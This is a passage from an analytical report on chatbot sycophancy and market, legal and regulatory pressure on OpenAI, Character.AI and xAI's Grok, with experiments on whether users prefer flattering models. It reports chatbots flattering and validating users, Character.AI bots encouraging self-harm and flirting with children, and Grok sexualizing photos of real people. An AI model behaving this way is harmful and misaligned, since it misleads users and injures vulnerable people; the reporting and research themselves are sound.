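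In the same memo, Altman asked for more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about the user, and mirror the user's tone. This can make the model more useful, for example as a tutor that remembers where a student got stuck last week. But some doctors and victims' advocates have suggested that personalization worsened some users' mental health problems, and a model with access to a user's beliefs has more opportunities to agree with them.

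### Warnings and a release date

The employees' warnings against relying too heavily on user signals were about the training of GPT-4o, well before the code red, so they are not evidence that anyone objected to the December memo. Engineers kept using the signals for later updates because GPT-4o had done so well with users.

Separately, some OpenAI employees asked to delay GPT-5.2, which was planned for release the week after the memo, so that the company could improve it. Executives overruled them. The Journal's sources gave no safety reason for the request, and the executives hoped the release would help most with coding and business customers. The episode is evidence that the rivalry hurried OpenAI, but not that the company knowingly released a flattering or dangerous model. Altman planned to end the code red after another model in January, which would have better images, more speed and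 a better personality.

The Journal's reporters also describe an older argument inside the company. Fidji Simo, who leads OpenAI's product work, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers cared more about systems that can reason through hard problems, which do less for someone who just wants help with an email. With the code red, the product side won, at least for eight weeks. Much of what Simo wanted, such as a faster and more reliable chatbot and users who knew about its existing features, had nothing to do with flattery. Competition was pushing OpenAI towards those improvements as well.

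### OpenAI's reply

A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI can make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable because it balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. The company also pointed to the limits it had put on user signals after the spring, and to a 65% fall in responses that broke its mental health guidance.

OpenAI had published the details behind the 65% figure in October. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on what a good response looks like. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, ChatGPT's answers in difficult mental health conversations fell short of its guidance 65% less often after the October 3 update. For conversations that suggested unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, the estimated reduction was about 80%. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o counted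 39% fewer undesirable answers on severe mental health symptoms and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings.

The improvement looks real, and it bears on some of the worst harm attributed to GPT-4o. It does less to address worries about the memo. OpenAI measured the improvement two months before Altman asked for better use of user signals, so the measurement cannot show what that instruction did. It also covers only conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence, and a model could handle those well but still praise users' poems regardless of quality.

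OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October version of GPT-5 with the August 15 version, which seems to be the release that made the model warmer after the backlash. On a new set of hard mental health conversations, the August version gave acceptable answers 27% of the time and the October version 93%. On emotional reliance, the figures were 51% and 98%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores overstate how often that model failed in ordinary use. The scores also don't show whether the added warmth did any harm, because the comparison leaves out the cooler GPT-5 of August 7.

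### GPT-4o's retirement

GPT-4o's supporters kept pressing OpenAI, and in October they filled a livestreamed question session with Altman. He said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that he promised then to keep it available to paying adults.

He kept that promise for less than four months. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company wrote that almost everyone had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision.

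The number of people 0.1% represents depends on which users OpenAI counted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculated about 100,000 from an estimate of 100 million daily users. The 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2025 would give 800,000.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people wanted to keep the model. Free users could not choose it, and subscribers had to turn on a setting for older models to find it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Some of the others may have preferred GPT-4o but stayed with the default, or given up on it once OpenAI began routing their emotional messages to other models. Even so, the number is small compared with the outcry in August. As in April, the most vocal users seem to have been a minority,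 although this time they were asking for the more flattering model.

OpenAI publicly attributed GPT-4o's retirement to low use, and Altman had said in August that usage would matter. According to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. By then, a California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. OpenAI was thus willing to disappoint some of its most devoted paying customers, but only after waiting six months and building replacements with some of GPT-4o's appeal. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

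OpenAI left GPT-4o available to software developers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found that some users who would not accept the replacements were using that access to build their own versions of the chatbot.

It is unclear whether the two alarms made ChatGPT more flattering. The sycophancy scores in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card date from August 2025, before either alarm. In its retirement announcement, the company described the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as improved but gave no sycophancy scores for them. It also promised further work on personality and on answers that users found preachy or overcautious. Preaching less could make a model franker or merely more compliant, and telling which would require a test.

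Complaints from GPT-4o's admirers are some indirect evidence that OpenAI had not gone back to that model's manner. In February 2026 they were still complaining that GPT-5.2 was cold by comparison and that its safeguards discouraged the relationships they had formed with the older model. If OpenAI had gone back, these users would probably have noticed early and been unlikely to object. But GPT-5.2 was nearly finished when Altman wrote his memo, so their complaints are little evidence of how his instruction affected later models.

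## Who forced a change when customers did not?

Some ChatGPT users complained loudly about the chatbot's flattery in April 2025. Character.AI and xAI's Grok had far fewer unhappy customers. Many teenagers were fond of the Character.AI chatbots that, according to several families' lawsuits, harmed them. People who asked Grok to undress strangers in photographs got the pictures they wanted. Both companies eventually imposed restrictions, and the order of events suggests who made them do it.

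### How Character.AI held attention

Former Google employees Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas launched Character.AI in 2021. Its users chat with fictional characters, imitations of celebrities or characters they create themselves. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN story, reports that the chatbots add gestures and facial expressions to their replies.

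In November 2025 TIME reported that more than 6 million people used them daily, for an average of 70 to 80 minutes. The Decoder compared the higher figure with TikTok's 95 minutes, YouTube's 84 and Instagram's 70, and suggested that this usage helped explain why Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was putting more emphasis on personalized chatbots. If so, competition was spreading the design to a much larger company.

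The users were also young. Sherwood News cites estimates that 52% of the site's US web visitors were aged 18 to 24, compared with 26% of ChatGPT's. These figures exclude anyone under 18.

Character.AI also emailed users to bring them back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a mother found messages with subject lines such as "Jump back in" on the phone of her daughter, who was about to start sixth grade. One led her to dozens of conversations, including one in which a character made coercive sexual remarks to the girl. The girl had kept using the app. It was her mother who was alarmed, and parents can't take an app away over conversations they don't know about.

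### From the first lawsuit to the ban

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that the company introduced changes the same day meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots. A company can hardly design such changes in a day, so Character.AI had either been working on them already or knew the lawsuit was coming.

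More families sued. Two in Texas alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a child to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). The company added warnings about excessive use, a separate model for under-18s and pop-ups that pointed to mental health resources, but it still let minors chat with the characters.

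These fixes left serious faults. In September 2025, when the company had been working on child safety for almost a year, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) reported on tests with accounts registered to children. It logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health, including one in which a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. Testers who look for harmful replies will probably find more of them than ordinary children do, so the count is a poor measure of how common such replies were.

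Meanwhile, Senate Democrats had questioned Character.AI and other companion apps about safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was examining how seven companies' chatbots affect children. In October the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Character.AI chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It had held more than 3,000 conversations, and it kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child. Character.AI later removed it and several others the Bureau had flagged.

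On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats by November 25. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. They could still make videos and stories with the characters.

### Why the company gave way

No one has shown that the ban was caused by customers leaving. The company expected to lose users because of it. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that "if it means some users churn, then some users churn". Sherwood News reported that teenagers who complained about the decision wanted their chatbots back. If the company had tried to keep those users or responded to their complaints, it would have kept the chats open.

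Regulators have the best claim to having forced the change, because the company gave their inquiries as part of its reason. The role of the lawsuits is disputed. Anand said they had nothing to do with the timing, and pointed to new research on the long-term effects of chatbots, including work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) presents the ban as following both pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. A company defending itself in court has an obvious reason not to describe a safety measure as a response to the plaintiffs, so I would not give Anand's denial much weight.

 

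Nolan's account of the ban mentions no pressure from app stores.

Anand said it would be "really sad" if companies banned minors and the users then moved to platforms that took less responsibility. He therefore welcomed a Senate bill to keep everyone under 18 off AI companion apps, and said that safety for minors "has to be regulated". Character.AI had called its own steps "more conservative than our peers", in a statement quoted in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). A company that restricts its product alone may lose users to laxer rivals, and a law that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. Anand also had a commercial interest in the bill, since it would impose on rivals a restriction that Character.AI had already accepted.

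The ban did not improve the chatbots for people who could still use them. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called it a "good first step" but said it left in place the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent.

### The bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Kentucky sued the company that same week. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. On October 12 the company filed for bankruptcy, which it blamed on "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

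The accounts suggest that Character.AI's bankruptcy was an ordinary business failure rather than the market's late punishment for a harmful product. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from a court declaration by Colin Adams, Anand's successor. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing alone in 2025, whereas its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its legal costs had contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

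That attention brought in little money. If revenue peaked when the company had about 6 million daily users, it earned less than a dollar a month from each. Long conversations also cost more to run than short ones. Koebler pointed out that larger AI companies can raise new cash or subsidize their chatbots from advertising, so a richer provider with the same faults might have survived the same lawsuits. No public figures show how many users or how much revenue Character.AI lost because of the ban, so the safer policy may also have hastened the end.

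The authorities had to step in again when the company put itself up for sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the platform held private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In November, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the terms of the sale or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. On December 2 the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million and said that no under-18 accounts or their data would go to the buyer (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adults' chat histories will go to the buyer if the court approves the sale. Adults who object can delete their accounts if they hear about the sale in time.

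### Grok and the people in the photographs

xAI owns the social network X, where users can tag Grok in a public post and have it reply. In late December 2025 many users began asking it to edit photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, to show them in bikinis or less.

Use of the feature soared. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from roughly 300,000 in the nine days before, and that at least 1.8 million of the later images were sexualized pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, but either would mean well over 100,000 sexualized images a day. They don't measure how many people joined X to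 make such images or left in disgust, but they contain no sign that customers were losing interest.

On January 9, 2026, X restricted Grok's image generation on its social network to paying subscribers, although it remained free in the separate Grok app. The British government objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. On January 12 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X, and on January 14 California's attorney general announced another. Later that day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26.

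The order of events suggests that governments forced the second, stricter change. X could have treated the first change as a business decision, since it gave people who wanted the feature a reason to subscribe. The stricter rule worked poorly at first. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement found that it still sexualized photographs in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person pictured had not consented.

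### A cost that customers don't pay

Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. It is a standard case of market failure, because neither the buyer nor the seller has to take the harm into account. Many of the women in the photographs had accounts on X, but closing them would not have stopped a stranger from uploading a picture and asking Grok to alter it.

Fines, damages and bans change the provider's calculation by adding a cost that does not depend on customers. In the earlier notation, a fault now pays only if

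*g* > *n* × *d* × *V* + *p* × *F*

where *p* is the chance that a court or regulator acts and *F* is the resulting cost to the provider, per user. Suppose a feature earns an extra $2 per user and no customer leaves over it, so that *n* × *d* × *V* is zero. If the chance of official action is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $20 per user before the feature stops paying. A national block is an especially heavy penalty, because the provider loses every user in the country at once, including the satisfied ones.

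Even a large penalty can be ineffective if *p* is small, and *p* depends on whether anyone can see the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that the misuse of AI for non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Grok was unusual in posting its pictures publicly, where journalists and campaigners could count them. Outsiders have much less evidence when an app makes such pictures privately.

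The European Union has since banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The EU added it to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment that entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on December 2. The ban also addresses Anand's worry about laxer rivals, at least for companies that operate legally in Europe. It is too recent for any evidence of how well it works against companies that don't.

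### What other companies did

Most of Grok's large competitors never needed such a law. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused when the Reuters reporters gave them the same kinds of requests. Their providers may have been protecting their reputations, business customers or legal position. These are all partly commercial motives, so the market did produce decent conduct from most of its biggest firms.

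That did little to help the people in the photographs. A user who dislikes flattery needs only one frank model to switch to, but someone whose picture is online needs every provider to refuse, because one willing provider is enough to do the harm. More competition makes it more likely that a frank model exists, but also that some provider will be willing to do the harm.

Apple and Google could in principle force a change, since their app stores control what most people can install on a phone. On January 9, three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok until xAI fixed the problem. The apps stayed in the stores, though a store can also pressure a developer privately, for instance by holding up an update. Advertisers also had some power. Several large ones stopped buying ads on X in November 2023, after Elon Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, but no comparable withdrawal became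 public in January 2026.

In 2025 Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters without permission. Disney's leverage came from copyright law. Disney has since agreed to pay $20 million for some of Character.AI's assets, including a license to its intellectual property.

### How long each correction took

| Product | Start of the count | Main correction | Time | Main pressure beforehand |
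|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Update fully released, April 25, 2025 | Decision to withdraw it, April 27 | 2 days | Users' complaints |
| Grok | Surge in image requests, December 31, 2025 | Limits for all users announced, January 14, 2026 | 2 weeks | Governments and regulators |
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | End of open-ended chats for minors, November 25, 2025 | 13 months | Families' lawsuits, regulators and legislators |

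The three counts start from different kinds of events, and none of the corrections was complete. OpenAI restored an earlier version that still flattered users, Grok's new limits did not always work, and Character.AI kept its chatbots available to adults.

The companies also had different amounts to lose, which would explain some of the gap between OpenAI's two days and Character.AI's 13 months. OpenAI had an older version ready to restore, and Character.AI was giving up part of its core audience. This explains xAI's delay less well, because xAI could have switched off photo editing for everyone on the first day, much as OpenAI restored an old model. On January 9, xAI switched off photo editing on X for people who didn't pay.

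## Do people choose the less flattering model?

Users' complaints and governments have each made providers change a model. Competition could do the same if people chose the franker assistant, but in experiments they tend to rate an agreeable chatbot above one that challenges them. They show little desire, however, for more flattery than ordinary chatbots already give.

### Three experiments side by side

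Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that took their side, and others got one that disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot took their side thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They also rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends.

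In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the author of a Reddit post whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They read an AI-written verdict and then wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read a disapproving verdict, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which they call personas:

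- The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful.
- The baseline persona had no such instructions, so it behaved as the model normally does.
- The soft-sycophantic persona had instructions to look for reasons why the user might be right and to criticize gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had instructions to agree with users even at the cost of accuracy.

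Two hundred people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day workweek, with one AI persona and then rated that persona. They rated the objective persona lower than any other on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the baseline on trust. The two flattering personas were rated no higher than the baseline. Yet the objective persona was by far the most reliable in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. It ended up correct on 82% of questions, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the hard-sycophantic persona. The raters never saw these results, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers.

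Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. Each person first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot rated the conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. The researchers acted on that last answer for a random 1% of participants.

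| Study | People and task | Comparison | Difference in users' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 800 people, a real quarrel | Chatbot that takes the user's side, against one that disapproves | Quality +0.46 and likely reuse +0.61, on 7-point scales |
| Naveed and Fain | 200 people, three policy discussions | Objective persona, against the baseline | Respect −0.78, satisfaction −0.64 and trust −0.52, on 5-point scales |
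| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 people, ten decisions | Extra-flattering chatbot, against an ordinary one | Usefulness −0.07 and enjoyment −0.03, on 5-point scales; wish for reuse −1.5 percentage points |

These differences vary greatly in size. A gap of 0.61 covers about 10% of the range of a seven-point scale, and a gap of 0.64 covers 16% of the range of a five-point scale. The extra flattery in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lowered scores by less than 2% of the scale, and its effect on reuse missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The underlying model mattered more to participants, who were over five percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

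### Why the results don't conflict

In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) quote the instructions for the two chatbots in their live experiment. The disapproving one had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The agreeable one endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Participants were in effect comparing an ordinary chatbot with one told to disapprove, so it isn't surprising that they preferred the ordinary one. They might also have liked a chatbot that weighed both sides of the quarrel, but the experiment didn't include one. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that people often mistook replies meant to be neutral for approval.

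Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to an ordinary chatbot. Their participants could avoid the added flattery but could not choose a chatbot franker than the original. Naveed and Fain tested changes in both directions and found that making the model franker lowered its ratings, while making it more flattering did not raise them. These results agree with both of the other studies.

The topic probably matters too. Someone discussing a quarrel with a sister has some pride at stake, whereas participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment divided a budget between two goods. They could earn a bonus for getting close to the best answer, which made useful advice worth more than praise. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may have stronger effects on decisions that touch people's identity or ego.

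They also measured what people chose. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning, but it moved people away from that leaning. Compared with having no chat, talking to it shrank the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers surveyed 249 experts, 82% expected the gap to grow.

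Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot still supplied information that people had overlooked. A person who is leaning towards a generous gift has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so one new reason against it can count for more than several familiar ones in favor. People's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. When the extra-flattering chatbot raised the supporting share to 77%, the gap between the two groups barely shrank. This suggests that flattery makes the advice worse, but that at the ordinary level the useful content outweighed it.

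This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that an agreeable chatbot makes people surer they are right, because Cheng and colleagues compared their agreeable chatbot with a disapproving one and had no group without a chatbot. Some of the difference must come from people whom the disapproving chatbot talked out of their position. The experiment can't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people more stubborn than they would have been on their own.

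Users may also rate an assistant lower for doing its job. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people came away less confident in their opinion 14% of the time with the objective persona and 4% of the time with the baseline. An adviser who points out a real difficulty should sometimes make people less confident, and that may feel unpleasant. In their other experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one persona. Users of the objective persona added about 15 words to a draft and users of the baseline about 9, but the finished emails were about equally good, so the franker feedback gave these users no benefit they could have noticed, at least on an easy task.

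### Is it the frankness or the manner?

Franker models are often colder, and users may dislike only the coldness. Naveed and Fain changed both agreement and tone in their instructions, so they could not tell which change had lowered the ratings.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people in three studies read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else and rate the chatbot's behavior. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers tended to think better of a chatbot the more excitement they saw in it, and worse of it the more obsequiousness they saw. The pattern for uncritical agreement was mixed. These are correlations between impressions from the same reader, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a provider changed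 its model. Still, they suggest that a provider could make its model less obsequious without losing much goodwill, as long as it kept the excitement.

In one of their Reddit experiments, Cheng and colleagues made some verdicts sound warm and human and others machine-like. The tone made no detectable difference to how much a flattering verdict persuaded people that they were in the right. A provider that only makes its model's language less gushing would therefore leave that harm in place.

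### Do current models already flatter the right amount?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation users like best. That would explain why users punish frankness but do not reward more flattery. It would also mean that competition tends to keep models roughly as flattering as they are now.

A simple formula helps to test the idea. Suppose how much users like a model depends on its level of flattery, *s*, like this:

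liking = *M* − (*s* − *s*\*)²

Here *s*\* is the users' favorite level of flattery, and *M* is how much they like a model at that level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank model has a flattery level of 3, an ordinary one 6 and a very flattering one 9. If users like the ordinary and the very flattering model equally, their favorite level must be halfway between them, at 7.5. If they like the very flattering model slightly less, as Conlon and Schwardmann found, their favorite is a little below 7.5. On this formula, the experiments suggest that users would like somewhat more flattery than they get, but less than the researchers added.

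Liking may instead rise until a model is agreeable enough and then level off, in which case extra flattery beyond that point gains a provider nothing. The existing data can't distinguish between these curves, partly because the researchers tested only a few widely spaced levels. Naveed and Fain also had only about 50 people rate each persona, and their baseline averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a more flattering persona to score higher.

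In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans each described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabeled chatbots (sycophantic, neutral and challenging), in random order. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

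This is the most direct evidence that people choose flattery, but the alternatives were again unusual. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers took ordinary GPT-4o replies and removed any validating language in a second step. The result was probably colder than any assistant the participants had used. Tastes also differed, since 45% of people preferred one of the two chatbots that did not flatter them. People who picked the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. A rival could try to win those customers with a franker product even if the majority did not switch.

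The best evidence that people like flattery only up to a point comes from a study of warmth, which is related to flattery but not the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to make it behave more or less like a friend. They used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (full of humor, claims to have feelings, and interest in the user). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday. People found moderately friendly versions the most engaging and likeable, and liked the most intense version less.

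Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from different companies for the same kind of behavior. The median model released in 2025 matched a setting of 0.28, which is on the friendly side but well short of the maximum. So on warmth, providers seem to have ended up fairly near what people like.

The case that competition corrects misbehavior is weaker for flattery. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 counts against it because users preferred a more flattering update to the existing version, although the update also changed other things. I think the experiments support only the more modest conclusion that large increases in flattery don't make a model more popular.

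These experiments provide even less evidence about small reductions in flattery, because none of them tested one. Naveed and Fain's objective persona was a large step. If ordinary models are at users' favorite level, the formula implies that a provider could make its model slightly franker and lose little, though it would not gain customers. Moving one step down from the favorite reduces liking by 1 unit, while moving three steps down reduces it by 9.

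### Can users tell when a chatbot flatters them?

People cannot choose a franker model on purpose unless they can recognize one. Readers in Rehani and colleagues' study could tell the difference, giving higher sycophancy scores to chatbots instructed to flatter than to those instructed to challenge the user. But these readers were judging praise directed at someone else, and a questionnaire asked them about flattery.

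Users are worse at noticing sycophancy when the chatbot is talking to them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with both a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Half said they noticed no difference. Some of the others attributed the differences to the task or to how they had worded their requests. A few treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a sign that the answer might be wrong. The 50% figure is rough because the sample was small and the conversations were short. The mistaken explanations also matter, because a user who blames their own wording has no reason to try another provider.

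Some users mistake a flattering chatbot for an objective one. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "honest", and their preprint adds that participants described the disapproving one this way about as often. In the Reddit experiment that measured perceived objectivity, people who thought the adviser was objective were also swayed more by its flattery. Rathje and colleagues reached a similar view in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, after three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. They wrote of people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI", as reported in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

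The hardest kind of sycophancy to detect involves no praise. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people played a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot showed them sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6, and they tried to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the real rule. Seeing 2-8-14 would show them that the guess was wrong.

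When the chatbot showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of players found the rule. When GPT-5.1 behaved as it normally does, only 5.9% did, about as few as when the researchers told the chatbot to pick examples that fitted the player's guess. Players who talked to the normal version also became more confident, even though most were wrong. They couldn't notice the fault because they never saw the examples the chatbot could have shown them. Players did no worse with a version instructed to praise them, with 11.8% finding the rule, so a user who watches only for compliments would miss the fault.

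Attentive users have found other ways to check for this. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they framed a question differently. One pretended to be a different person to see whether the answer would change. These checks work on hidden agreement as well as praise, but they take effort, and only users who are already suspicious think of them.

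### What a long field study would need to show

Most of these experiments measured opinions after a conversation lasting minutes. A provider cares whether people are still customers months later, and their opinions may have changed by then. Two longer studies had conflicting results.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendly versions of the model scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement on a 100-point scale after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to like the friendly versions less and the cold ones more. If the appeal of flattery fades in the same way, a short A/B test overstates it, and customers would like a franker rival more after using it for a while. But people with the friendly versions became more attached to them even as they liked them less, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

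Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks and found no such fading. People who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than with a neutral chatbot. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Agreement may keep its appeal longer than charm because each new problem gives people another chance to hear that they were right.

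Neither study can show whether people would leave a chatbot, because participants were doing a paid task with one the researchers had assigned. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people dropped out at about the same rate whichever chatbot they had, but they would have lost part of a $10 bonus by quitting. Batista and Griffiths's guessing game gives slight evidence that a chatbot's responses can affect whether people quit. About 16% of the players who saw random numbers never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose chatbot kept confirming their guesses. Some may have quit because the game was frustrating, but the researchers did not ask.

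A better study would randomly assign real customers of a chatbot to either the current model or a slightly franker one with the same warmth and abilities, for at least several months. It would record cancellations and use of rival products as well as ratings, and follow up on how people's decisions turned out. It would also need to be very large. If 5% of subscribers cancel in a given month with the current model and 5.5% with the franker one, researchers would need about 31,000 subscribers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Academics can rarely recruit that many people, but a large provider easily could.

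Competition favors frankness only if customers with the franker model stay at least as long as customers with the flattering one, even if they like it less in the first week. It would be stronger evidence if customers left the flattering model after it encouraged them in a bad decision, because that would mean they had traced the harm to its advice.

The study should also tell some customers which model is less flattering and let them switch. Cheng and colleagues suggested in their preprint that preferences may change once people can see the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles is enough by itself, since most of their participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three. But their chatbots had no labels, so they could not test what people would choose if they knew which one was sycophantic.

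## Do users leave, and does leaving change anything?

An experiment that assigns people a chatbot can't show whether customers would leave it. In late February 2026, many customers left ChatGPT, some of them for Claude. They were protesting OpenAI's contract with the US military, not ChatGPT's answers. Within three days, OpenAI agreed to amend the contract.

### The Pentagon's two suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI prototypes. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end the contract and label Anthropic a national security risk. Dario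 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months.

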